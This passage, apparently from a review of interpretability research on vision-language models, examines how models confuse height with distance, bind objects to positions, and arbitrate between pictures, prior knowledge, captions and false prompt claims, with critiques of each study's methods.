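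Even when the pictures are balanced, differences between the questions can confound the results. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, placed shapes of various colours and sizes on a 4 × 4 grid and used templates for seven types of question, such as counting and comparison. A probe on activations averaged over all tokens in layer 21 of Qwen3-VL identified the question type with 99.4% accuracy, against about 14% with shuffled labels, but it may have relied on the wording of each type's templates. A similar probe early in the image encoder, which never receives the question, scored about 34%, so the pictures probably also differed between question types.

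Some properties cannot all vary independently, because geometry connects them. An object's size in the picture depends on its real size and its distance, so fixing any two of these determines the third. Distance also determines height in the picture for objects on a level floor. If the camera points straight ahead from a height H and has focal length f, the point where an object at distance Z touches the floor appears

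fH / Z

below the horizon. With a camera 1.5 metres up and a focal length of 600 pixels, that is 300 pixels for an object 3 metres away and 150 pixels for one 6 metres away. However the researcher arranges objects on this floor, the farther one stands higher in the picture.

### Height and distance in photographs

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, investigated whether VLMs use this rule instead of judging distance. They sorted questions about distance by whether the farther object was higher in the picture, which fits the rule, or lower, which contradicts it. They set a question aside as ambiguous if the two objects' vertical positions differed by less than 5% of the picture's height.

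| | Fit the rule | Contradict the rule | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench (indoor scenes) | 976 (80.9%) | 129 (10.7%) | 101 (8.4%) |
| CV-Bench, depth questions | 363 (60.5%) | 65 (10.8%) | 172 (28.7%) |

This imbalance can hide a serious weakness. A model that gets 90% of the fitting questions right but only 50% of the contradicting ones would score 85% on the unambiguous questions in EmbSpatial-Bench. If both kinds were equally common, it would score 70%.

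Every model that Min and colleagues tested did worse on questions that contradict the rule. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 73.3% on questions that fit the rule and 41.7% on those that contradict it. Min and colleagues also trained three small open models (Molmo, NVILA and Qwen2.5-VL) on up to two million spatial questions. The training narrowed NVILA's gap on CV-Bench from 34.4 points to 3.4, but widened Qwen2.5-VL's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench from 22.1 points to 36.9.

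Height may not be the only reason for these gaps. When the nearer object appears higher in the image, it is often hanging from the ceiling or standing on furniture, so the contradicting questions may also involve smaller, stranger or partly hidden objects. CV-Bench has only 65 such questions, so a single answer changes the score on them by 1.5 points.

### SpatialTunnel

To separate height from distance, Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a set of generated pictures showing the view straight down a square tunnel. Objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. Moving an object around the tunnel changes its position in the picture but not its depth, the distance along the tunnel from the camera.

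Each picture shows two objects at fixed depths. Each object can take 16 positions around the tunnel, which gives a 16 × 16 grid of arrangements. The researchers rendered every arrangement 12 times with random shapes, colours, sizes and lighting, making 3,072 pictures. They asked four questions about each picture, using "closer" and "farther" with the objects named in both orders, which gave 12,288 inputs. "Yes" is correct for two of the four questions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

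A model's score on a question is the probability it gives to the correct answer when choosing between "yes" and "no". A model that guesses scores 0.5 on average. The table shows results for questions that fit the rule, followed by those that contradict it:

| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench | SpatialTunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 63.5% / 34.9% | 93.1% / 75.4% | 0.565 / 0.487 |
| NVILA | 49.0% / 27.1% | 74.4% / 40.0% | 0.504 / 0.471 |
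| NVILA, 2 million extra questions | 60.7% / 41.1% | 97.2% / 93.8% | 0.875 / 0.749 |
| RoboRefer | 87.0% / 59.7% | 98.9% / 95.4% | 0.816 / 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.7% / 32.6% | 75.5% / 55.4% | 0.776 / 0.360 |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 73.3% / 41.7% | 98.1% / 90.8% | 0.948 / 0.880 |

RoboRefer is a robotics model with the same base as NVILA, trained on more than 20 million samples.

Qwen2.5-VL shows the shortcut most clearly. Its score of 0.360 is well below guessing, so height misled it. NVILA's scores are uninformative because they were near 0.5, close to guessing, in both conditions. Not all models follow the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answers were slightly more accurate when the rule was wrong (93.3%) than when it was right (90.5%). GPT-5.2 scored 67.3% and 55.2% by default, and 98.0% and 92.2% with reasoning.

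The tunnel images still contain other cues. Objects farther down a straight tunnel usually appear nearer the centre of the picture, and the farther object in SpatialTunnel was always physically larger. Both cues hold equally whether the farther object is higher or lower, so they cannot explain the effect of height. But a model could use them to answer correctly without judging depth.

In a second version, Min and colleagues kept the depths fixed and enlarged the farther object in steps while shrinking the nearer one. After training on two million questions, Molmo scored 0.888 when the farther object was a third the size of the nearer one, but 0.643 when it was three times as large. Before training, the two scores were 0.609 and 0.553. Training improved Molmo's answers overall but made them more dependent on size.

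### Overlapping directions inside the model

Min and colleagues also looked for the confusion between height and distance in the models' activations. They used pairs of questions that swap two objects in the same picture, such as "Is the cup above or below the plate?" and "Is the plate above or below the cup?" They recorded the residual stream h at the final token, at one layer for each model family, and calculated the difference:

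δ = h(second question) − h(first question).

Subtracting removes what the two runs have in common. The researchers then averaged these differences separately for "above", "below", "far" and "close" to get four vectors, written μ here. Their vertical-distance entanglement index is

VD-EI = ¼ [cos(μ_above, μ_far) + cos(μ_below, μ_close) − cos(μ_above, μ_close) − cos(μ_below, μ_far)],

where cos is cosine similarity. If "above" and "far" point in unrelated directions, the index is 0. If their similarity is 0.6, and "below" and "close" are their exact opposites, all four terms contribute 0.6 and the index is 0.6.

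The index ranged from 0.28 to 0.61 across 16 models and trained versions, using pictures from EmbSpatial-Bench. Min and colleagues conclude that the models represent height and distance in overlapping directions. But "far" objects are higher in most of those pictures, so the index could be high even if a model doesn't confuse the two relations. For example, a model could represent them in completely separate directions but register both at the final token with equal strength. If the pairs have the same mix as the benchmark, the average "far" difference would then include about 0.7 of the "above" direction (80.9% minus 10.7%), and the index would be about 0.57. Calculating the index on SpatialTunnel would help to settle whether the pictures explain the high values.

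Words may also contribute to the overlap. The model prepares its answer at the final token, and "above" and "far" may have related directions in a language model even without a picture. Describing the same scenes in text instead of showing them in images would show how much of the overlap remains.

The researchers also measured coherence, the average similarity between individual differences on one axis after reversing the sign for the opposite relation. Coherence was 0.04–0.18 for distance and 0.23–0.83 for height, so the models' direction for distance was much less consistent. Models with higher distance coherence in SpatialTunnel also tended to do better on contradicting questions in the two other benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. But most of these models were versions of the same three, so they are not independent cases.

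These results suggest that the accuracy gaps may arise because a model without a clear direction for distance uses height instead. However, a lower index did not always come with a smaller gap or higher accuracy. Molmo had the lowest index (0.28) but a larger gap on EmbSpatial-Bench than NVILA, whose index was 0.54. In SpatialTunnel, RoboRefer had a lower index than the fully trained NVILA (0.36 against 0.55) but gave the correct final answer to fewer contradicting questions (87.9% against 95.5%). Min and colleagues did not change any activations, so they have not shown that the overlap causes the errors. One could test this by adding the "above" direction at the final token and checking whether the model's answers about distance change.

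### From coloured squares to photographs

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, did intervene. They studied how a model links an object to its position, starting with very simple pictures and making them gradually more natural:

- three coloured squares in a row or column
- three coloured shapes
- three pictures of real objects, such as an apple and a hat
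- composites of two photographs, with a shared object in the middle
- unmodified photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

For squares, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". In one experiment, the researchers patched the final token between two runs with different colours and directions. Suppose the receiver picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the correct answer is "red", the colour on the left. In the donor picture, the correct answer is "black", the colour on the right. If the patch has no effect, the model still outputs "red". If it transfers the colour, the model outputs "black". If it transfers only the position, the model outputs "blue", the colour on the right of the receiver picture.

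In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching at layers up to 19 gave the answer "red", patching at layers 20–22 gave "blue", and patching at later layers gave "black". The final token thus receives the target's position first and then its colour. All five models showed this sequence, but at different layers. If the same colours had been in the same places in both pictures, the position and colour explanations would have predicted the same answer.

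To find out where the position comes from, Cui and colleagues trained probes on the image tokens that covered the objects, just before those tokens entered the language model. The probes identified left, middle and right almost perfectly. When the researchers applied them to the background, the probes also identified the position of the nearest object in long strips above and below it.

The leftmost square was always in the same place, so a probe like this could be using either the object's place in the picture or its order among the objects. To separate the two, the researchers shifted the whole row left or right so that one spot held the last square in some pictures and the first in others. A probe trained on both arrangements identified the order correctly, so the tokens must contain information beyond location. They do contain location information too, because a probe trained on only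 one arrangement mostly failed on the other.

To test whether the answer depends on this information, Cui and colleagues swapped position without changing colour. Suppose the receiver picture has red on the left and blue on the right, and the donor has them the other way round. Copying the donor's right-hand strip into the left of the receiver leaves a red square on the left, but its tokens now carry information from the right. They also copied the donor's left-hand strip into the right of the receiver. When they asked for the colour on the left, Qwen2-VL switched from "red" to "blue". Patching only the squares did not reliably change the answer.

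This suggests that much of the information about position is in the background, so a study that patches only the tokens covering an object could miss it. But the two strips covered about two-thirds of the picture, while the squares covered only 8 of its 144 tokens. Patching the background strips without the squares would measure the background's contribution more directly.

The researchers then tried to remove the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on squares fell from 100% to 60%, where chance was 33%. Patching the square tokens alone now changed the answer, but only in layers 11–20. Cui and colleagues conclude that the language model can also determine the order itself, through a weaker second mechanism. However,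 the replacement squares still encoded a middle position, so the model received contradictory information about position as well as losing the encoder's information about order.

Pixtral, a 12-billion-parameter model, did not fit this account. Swapping the strips worked only in layers 8–17, the same layers where the language model's own mechanism appeared. Pixtral seems to get little information about order from its encoder, which may be why it scored only 55% on squares.

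Unmodified photographs have no counterparts that differ in only one respect, so the researchers could not use patching. Instead, they added the probes' directions, multiplied by a strength α, to all the image tokens. They asked smaller models whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it, and counted an answer as correct only if the model answered correctly with the two options in either order.

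| | Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Qwen2-VL (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| Errors corrected, best α for each question | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Errors corrected, one α for all questions | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Errors corrected, α chosen on other questions | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Same, with random directions | 11.3% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy on all questions, α = 6 | 53.6% | 70.9% |

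The first correction rate is an upper bound because every question had several chances to be corrected. The fourth and fifth rows combine the results for horizontal and vertical questions, and come from small samples. The last row also counts previously correct answers that the intervention made wrong. For Gemma 3, these new errors almost cancelled the gains.

The directions clearly have some effect on answers about photographs, but the reason is less clear. The intervention adds the same vector to every image token, so it adds no information about which object is where. It might make the model rely more on the position information already present. Scaling up each token's own position component would be a better test of whether that information was too weak. A direction learned from left and right also corrected 33% of errors about above and below, almost as many as the vertical direction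 (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared code for order, but the result would also fit a more general effect on how the model uses position.

### The same task in pictures and in text

Researchers can also keep the task the same and replace the picture with text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, did this for five tasks. For counting, the model saw either a picture of objects or a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", followed by the question of how many trees there were. The other tasks were arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. Models usually did better with text (the first figure in each pair) than with pictures (the second):

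| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Order of colours | Facts | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

For each version of a task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons sufficient to perform it. They estimated the effect of patching each component and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then replaced the activations of all other components with activations from a prompt that had a different answer, and chose the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

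The picture and text circuits had little in common. On a scale where 0% is the overlap between random circuits and 100% is a perfect match, they overlapped by 12% at the question tokens, even though the words there were nearly identical. The overlap was 38% at the final token and almost zero at the tokens holding the picture or text. A neuron that matters for counting objects in pictures may therefore be unimportant for counting words in a list.

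Different components can still do the same job. When Nikankin and colleagues exchanged the two circuits' components at the question tokens or the final token, the circuits worked almost as well. When they exchanged the components that process the picture or text, the circuits worked no better than with random components. This suggests that the circuits differ mainly in how they process the picture or text before the model combines it with the question.

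Low overlap may also come from the method, because two different sets of components can both be sufficient when components duplicate one another. Splitting the picture questions in half and finding a circuit for each half would show how much overlap to expect between circuits for the same kind of question.

The researchers noticed that image-token activations became more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, perhaps too late for the rest of the model to use them. So they ran each picture through the model twice, copying image-token activations from a later layer of the first run into an earlier layer of the second. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. They reported the best of many layer combinations, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Doing the same with text produced smaller gains for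 about 79% of the combinations, which suggests that extra computation doesn't fully explain the improvement.

The text and image versions of a task also differ in more than format. The text version of a CLEVR scene lists the colours from left to right and leaves out shape, size and depth, so the model does not have to find the objects or work out their order. When a task shows a photograph of a person instead of giving their name, the model must first recognise them. Nikankin and colleagues removed some unintended clues, such as a basketball in a photograph of a basketball player, but a difference between the text and image circuits could still reflect the extra steps that images require.

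### Control and naturalness

Psychologists have long faced the same choice between controlled and natural material. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare two traditions that interpretability researchers could learn from. In psychophysics, people respond to very simple stimuli, such as lines or dots on a screen, so that the experimenter can isolate one ability. In neuroethology, researchers observe animals' natural behavior and then look for the mechanisms behind it.

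In photographs, a cat's shape and fur always occur together, so no number of photographs would show which of them a network uses. An unnatural picture can separate the two, as in the example He and colleagues give of a cat with the texture of an elephant. Using mismatched pictures, researchers found that image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. SpatialTunnel applies the same idea to height and distance.

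The argument for natural material is that it shows which behaviour matters in practice. He and colleagues suggest analysing a model on the inputs it receives in real use to find its most common behaviours, rather than having researchers decide on their own which ones to explain.

*A neural network walks into a lab* (Ma and Peters, 2020) emphasizes choosing informative stimuli. Machine-learning researchers often test a network on a representative sample of photographs. Cognitive scientists instead vary a stimulus in steps over the range where responses change most. The size experiment in SpatialTunnel follows this approach. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues chose scenes with four objects because three were too easy and five made the models much less accurate.

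Ma and Peters also warn that a network trained on a simplified task may learn a strategy that would fail in the real world. The problem is different for VLMs, which learn mostly from natural pictures, but a simple test image may still allow a strategy that a cluttered one does not. With three squares on a white background, for example, the model hardly has to search for the right object. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL used a different internal route to locate objects in photographs than in pictures of single shapes.

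Repeating an experiment on photographs shows whether a result extends beyond the generated scenes, as long as the experiment stays the same. It doesn't strengthen the evidence for the cause, because photographs bring back the associations that the generated scenes removed. Cui and colleagues swapped strips in the generated pictures and the composites, but could only add directions in the COCO photographs. Their COCO results show that these directions can affect answers about ordinary scenes, but not that the encoder is the main source of position information in those scenes or that the information lies in strips.

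In a closer replication, Zhou selected sparse autoencoder features on the generated grids, then used the same features on photographs without reselecting them. Changing the strength of two sets of features together lowered accuracy on both the grids and the photographs.

If patching gives different results on squares and on photographs, the difference could have many causes. Changing one property of the images at a time narrows them down. Cui and colleagues put their squares and shapes on 15 real backgrounds and still had to patch whole strips to change the answer, so the plain white background was not responsible for that result. A researcher could next add more objects, then vary their sizes, and repeat the same patch at each step.

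## Images that contradict prior knowledge or the accompanying text

A model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a yellow banana may have used the picture or its prior knowledge of bananas from training. Both sources give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. A picture of a blue banana can distinguish them, because "blue" must come from the picture and "yellow" almost certainly comes from prior knowledge.

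Asking two questions about each picture gives four cases, with these correct answers:

| Question | Yellow banana | Blue banana |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is this banana? | Yellow | Blue |
| What colour are most bananas? | Yellow | Yellow |

An activation that reflects the picture's colour differs between the two columns, regardless of the question. An activation that reflects the answer differs only in the top right case. But an activation that responds to anything odd also differs between the columns. Adding an object that is normally blue, such as a blueberry, separates oddness from colour because the blue version looks normal and the yellow one looks odd.

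### Visual CounterFact

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset of such pictures called Visual CounterFact. They began with objects that have a typical colour. Some came from a survey in which at least 30% of participants had named a particular colour when describing the object. Others came from the category lists of two image collections, and GPT-4o supplied their typical colours. The researchers found three pictures of each object through Google Images, preferably on a white background. GPT-4o rated how realistic each picture looked and whether it showed the right object in the right colour. They kept the best picture of each object, which left 575 objects.

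To choose a new colour, they asked LLaVA-NeXT what colour the object was and picked at random from the five common colours it rated least likely, avoiding colours close to the original. They then outlined the object with a segmentation tool and changed only its hue, which preserved texture and shading. Grey and black objects needed hand-written rules because they have almost no hue.

A second part of the dataset, with 877 pairs of pictures, reverses the usual relative sizes of objects, for example by making a fly larger than a strawberry. One object is 250 pixels across and the other 80, and both stand on the same dashed line so that the smaller one doesn't just look farther away.

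GPT-4o checked the original photographs but not the edited ones. As in V-SEAM, an activation that differs between the original and edited versions may reflect traces of editing. The new colours are those to which LLaVA-NeXT assigned the lowest probability, so the conflict may be weaker for other models.

The table shows accuracy on the colour pictures:

| Model | "This" object, original | "This" object, recoloured | "Most" objects, original | "Most" objects, recoloured |
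|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models rarely had trouble reporting an unusual colour. Their main weakness was that they often answered "blue" when the question was about strawberries in general. The high scores in the fourth column do not prove that the models knew the typical colours, because the original pictures also show those colours. Asking the same questions without a picture would test this.

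Golovanevsky and colleagues also steered the models. They used the recoloured picture as input and subtracted the average activation at the final token for the "most" question from the average for the "this" question. Adding this difference over several layers changed 90–94% of the typical-colour answers to the colour in the picture. Subtracting it changed only 46–57% of the picture-colour answers to the typical colour.

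### Blue bananas in ten models

Models usually report the colour they are shown, but they sometimes answer "yellow" for a blue banana. Either the language model never received the colour in a usable form, or it did but prior knowledge influenced the answer more. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tests these explanations in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 colour items and 727 size items from Visual CounterFact.

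The researchers applied the logit lens to the final token at every layer and compared the scores of the two colour words. For each word, they used the highest score among six ways of writing it, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". They looked for the crossover, the first layer at which the pictured colour overtakes the typical one and stays ahead. On average, the crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

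At the last layer, the pictured colour scored higher for 58% of items in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision, though the two models' crossovers came at similar depths. The percentage was often higher in larger models. It was 87% in the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2, and it rose from 75% to 96% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL.

In three models, an average of 81.7% of items had the same outcome with all eight wordings of the colour question. The size results are less reliable because agreement between "larger" and "smaller" questions was low, as described earlier. A correct answer to "Which is bigger?" may not mean that the model compared the two objects.

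To measure how strongly the new colour affected a model, the researchers compared its activations h for the two versions of each picture:

d = ‖h(blue banana) − h(yellow banana)‖.

The distance d is the length of the difference between the two vectors, measured at three-quarters of the crossover's depth. If errors came from weak perception, d should be smaller for items where the typical colour scored higher. The table shows results for six of the models. The third column gives the average d for items where the pictured colour scored higher, divided by the average for the rest.

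| Model | Items where the typical colour scored higher | Ratio of average d | Answers flipped, all positions patched | Answers flipped, image tokens patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 33 | 1.20 | 78% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 56 | 0.81 | 73% | 73% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 136 | 1.02 | 60% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 137 | 1.02 | 82% | 57% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 39 | 0.96 | 84% | 84% |
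| InternVL2 (8 billion) | 212 | 0.96 | 63% | 51% |

In six of the ten models, d did not differ significantly between the two groups, and in three of the other four it was larger for the errors. Linear probes were about equally confident on both groups. The researchers conclude that the models perceive the colour but fail at a later step, termed arbitration.

The last two columns come from activation patching on 100 colour items per model. The researchers ran the model on the blue banana image and, at one layer near the crossover, copied in activations from the yellow banana image. Patching every position flipped 60–84% of answers from the pictured colour to the typical one in the nine models tested, while patching only the final token flipped 0–1%.

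Patching every position at a layer gives the later layers exactly what they received in the run with the yellow banana, so the next word has to be the same as in that run, whichever layer the researchers choose. The rate is below 100% because some answers were already "yellow" and some became a third word. The donor picture always showed the typical colour, so the design could hardly have produced flips towards the unusual colour. The researchers nevertheless interpret the absence of such flips among the 900 patched items as a one-way causal effect.

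Patching the image tokens alone flipped 51–84% of answers, while patching the text tokens alone flipped at most 2%, so at this depth the answer still depended mostly on colour information at the image tokens. Patching the final token had almost no effect because later layers could still bring "blue" to it from the image tokens. Cui and colleagues transferred colours by patching the final token at late layers, although the researchers suggest that final-token patching does not work for VLMs in general.

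### Does similar encoding mean that perception was intact?

The similar values of d are weaker evidence for intact perception than they seem, because d measures the size of the change in activations but not its direction. For example, if one number in the activation reflects blueness and another reflects oddness, changes of (4, 3) and (0, 5) in those two numbers both have length 5, but only the first contains information about the colour.

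The probes may have the same weakness. They appear to distinguish recoloured pictures from originals rather than identify the colour, so they could succeed by detecting traces of editing. The researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a better test. One could train a probe to recognise blue in some objects, then test it on the blue bananas that the model called yellow.

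The two groups of items also contain different objects. Larger objects cover more image tokens, which could increase d even if the model encodes their colour no better. If errors were more common for large objects, this could hide a loss of colour information. Comparing objects that cover similar areas would remove this problem.

It is also unclear how many of the errors were real. InternVL2 was correct on 58% of the 493 items when its answers were judged by comparing the scores of two words. In a later steering experiment, its accuracy before any steering was 83.6% on 293 of these items. Random selection of items could not plausibly explain such a large gap, so the two measures probably count different things. Many of InternVL2's 212 errors may therefore disappear when the model writes out its answer.

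The study also compares possible predictors of success across seven models. The gap between the two words' scores at the last layer predicted the success rate well (a rank correlation of 0.85), while d did not (0.20). But an item counts as a success when the word for the pictured colour has the higher score, so the first correlation was almost guaranteed.

Steering provides some further evidence. The researchers either added the average difference in activations between recoloured and original pictures to every token, or adjusted sparse autoencoder features that differed between the two. At the best layers, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. This was a net correction of less than a quarter of InternVL2's errors, so the experiment does not show that the right colour was available to the model in most of the cases it got wrong.

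Veikherman and colleagues' readout gives more direct evidence because it tests for the correct attribute itself, which it detected for most errors about ordinary photographs. Arbitration may therefore explain many of a VLM's errors, but a sizeable minority could still come from perception.

### The same picture with two questions

The arbitration study changes the picture but not the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* instead changes only the question, from "What color is this strawberry?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?" Both runs use the same recoloured picture, so the traces of editing are the same. This study covers five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

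The researchers used only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly. This left 73 to 212 of the 467, because accuracy on the "usually" question was only 17.7–55.7% when the picture showed the wrong colour.

They patched the final token in both directions. Copying from the "this" run into the "usually" run tests whether the answer changes from "red" to "blue", and copying the other way tests the reverse. They then looked for attention heads that had strong effects in both directions, found 8 to 24 in each model, and set their outputs at the final token to zero. The third and fourth columns of the table give the first layer at which patching changed half of the answers:

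| Model | Pictures used | "This" into "usually" | "Usually" into "this" | "Usually" answers changed without the heads | "This" answers changed without the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) | 73 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 212 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 80 | Layer 12 | Layer 31 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 (3 billion) | 121 | Layer 13 | Layer 25 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
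| PaliGemma 2 (10 billion) | 177 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The researchers conclude that VLMs answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from prior knowledge instead. The patching results also show that the final token can determine the answer in later layers.

However, the heads may carry the instruction to use prior knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The two runs differ in the word "usually", and if switching off the heads removes this word's effect, the model will answer as if the question were about the picture. Asking the "usually" question without a picture would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered "red" with the heads switched off, its knowledge of strawberries would be intact, and the heads would only affect whether it used that knowledge.

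The choice of heads also affects how one-sided the result looks. As a check, the researchers kept the question the same, varied the picture, and selected a new set of heads. Switching these off changed more "this" answers than "usually" answers in three of the five models. In the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, for example, it changed 40.6% of "this" answers and 1.4% of "usually" answers. The researchers stress that these effects on "this" answers were still smaller than the 68–96% in the main experiment. But the two experiments switched off different heads, so this is weak evidence that answers from the picture are harder to disrupt. The researchers recommend an experiment that pairs each question with each picture.

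In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads attended more to the image for "this" questions than for "usually" questions. In PaliGemma 2, their attention to the image hardly changed, although switching them off had just as much effect. The attention mask may explain this difference, because PaliGemma's image tokens can reflect the question. In a causal model, image tokens cannot reflect a question that comes after the image, so a head can extract something different only by attending differently or by reading text tokens.

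### Captions that contradict the picture

The conflicting information can also come from the text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat". They asked the models either what the image showed or what the caption described. Both questions use the same picture and caption, so a model that relies more on one source has high accuracy on the question about that source and low accuracy on the other. They also tested each source alone to check that the models could identify its content.

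Accuracy fell in nearly all cases when the image and caption disagreed, but the four models differed in which source they favoured. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image. Qwen2.5-VL did well at reporting both sources for photographs from Pascal VOC, but on CIFAR-10 it reported the image correctly only 34.5% of the time and the caption 98.3%. CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which may have weakened the visual evidence. The prompt also listed five possible answers, including the true label and the caption's label, so the caption's label appeared twice in the text and the true label once. This would favour the caption in a model that tends to copy words from its prompt.

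After the early layers, linear probes could decode both the image's label and the caption's label from the activations, regardless of which one the question asked about. Another probe detected whether the two labels matched, with nearly perfect accuracy on Pascal VOC in the last layers. Hua and colleagues checked that this probe had not just memorised pairs of labels by training it on two-thirds of the classes and testing it on pairs from the remaining third. In the middle layers, it did as well on the new classes as on the ones used in training.

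They also grouped the activations into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched each source's labels. Models were more accurate when the clusters matched the requested source's labels better than the other source's, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and questions. This close relationship is unsurprising because they used the last layer, where activations largely reflect the word the model is about to produce.

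The interventions provide stronger evidence. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of single attention heads at the final token by factors from −10 to 10. Using 100 picture-caption pairs from Pascal VOC, they found heads in Qwen2.5-VL that promoted the image's label, heads that promoted the caption's label, and "router" heads that promoted whichever source the question asked about. The table shows accuracy after they multiplied one head's output by 10, with image questions first and caption questions second:

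| Head amplified | Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 | Bird colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% / 86.0% | 34.5% / 98.3% | 59.4% / 78.1% |
| Router head | 95.2% / 92.3% | 44.5% / 98.1% | 60.8% / 73.2% |
| Image head | 96.3% / 55.0% | 47.5% / 90.5% | 63.1% / 43.5% |
| Caption head | 73.5% / 96.3% | 24.8% / 99.3% | 40.3% / 95.6% |

If the researchers had asked only image questions, the router head and the image head would have looked the same. The effects mostly carried over to datasets that the researchers had not used to find the heads. But a tenfold increase is far outside the normal range, so these results show what the heads can do rather than how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

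### Prompts that assert something false

A prompt can also include a false claim without presenting it as a separate source. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three models to "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" when the image showed only three. They had first asked each model to count the waterlilies and kept only the pictures it counted correctly, so an inability to count would not explain the errors.

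The models usually gave the true number when a picture contained two to four objects. When it contained more than four, they followed the prompt in up to 80–90% of cases, even when the prompt considerably overstated the number. For example, they would describe fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models were also less confident about larger numbers when simply asked to count. The tendency to follow the prompt was moderately correlated with this uncertainty in Qwen2-VL (0.37) and Janus-Pro (0.46), but the correlation was only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision. A model may count correctly on the first question despite weak visual evidence, so some of these errors may reflect weak perception as well as copying.

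To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all token positions. This removes the head's token-specific contribution. They selected the heads whose replacement most often restored the true number, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models, and disabled each model's set together. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

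| Model | False number, normal run | False number, random heads disabled | False number, selected heads disabled | True number, normal run | True number, selected heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary counting questions hardly changed, except for a gain of about four points in LLaVA-OneVision. Disabling ten heads instead of three in Qwen2-VL lowered the success rate from 67% to 3%, probably because it disrupted the model's text generation in general.

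The same heads also affected answers about colour, which is good evidence that they are not specific to numbers. The researchers showed the models pictures from Visual CounterFact and asked them to describe an object, but named the wrong colour in the prompt. Disabling the heads reduced errors from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement came from the 10–16% of new answers that mentioned no colour.

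The heads probably come from the language models rather than from visual training. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, Qwen2. They share the two most influential heads, both in the first layer, and five of the top ten.

Disabling these heads might also prevent a model from using numbers in a prompt when it should. The researchers tested copying with sentences that named an object, and the models still repeated 96–100% of them correctly. Asking "Are there more than four waterlilies?" would test directly whether the models could still use a number from the prompt.

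### Conflict pictures and ordinary questions

Images that contradict prior knowledge, such as a picture of a blue banana, are rare, and a model may process them differently from ordinary pictures. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, using absurd scenes such as a wolf howling at the sun. Two models had to complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". Of the listed answers, both models gave by far the highest probability to "moon" without the picture and to "sun" with it.

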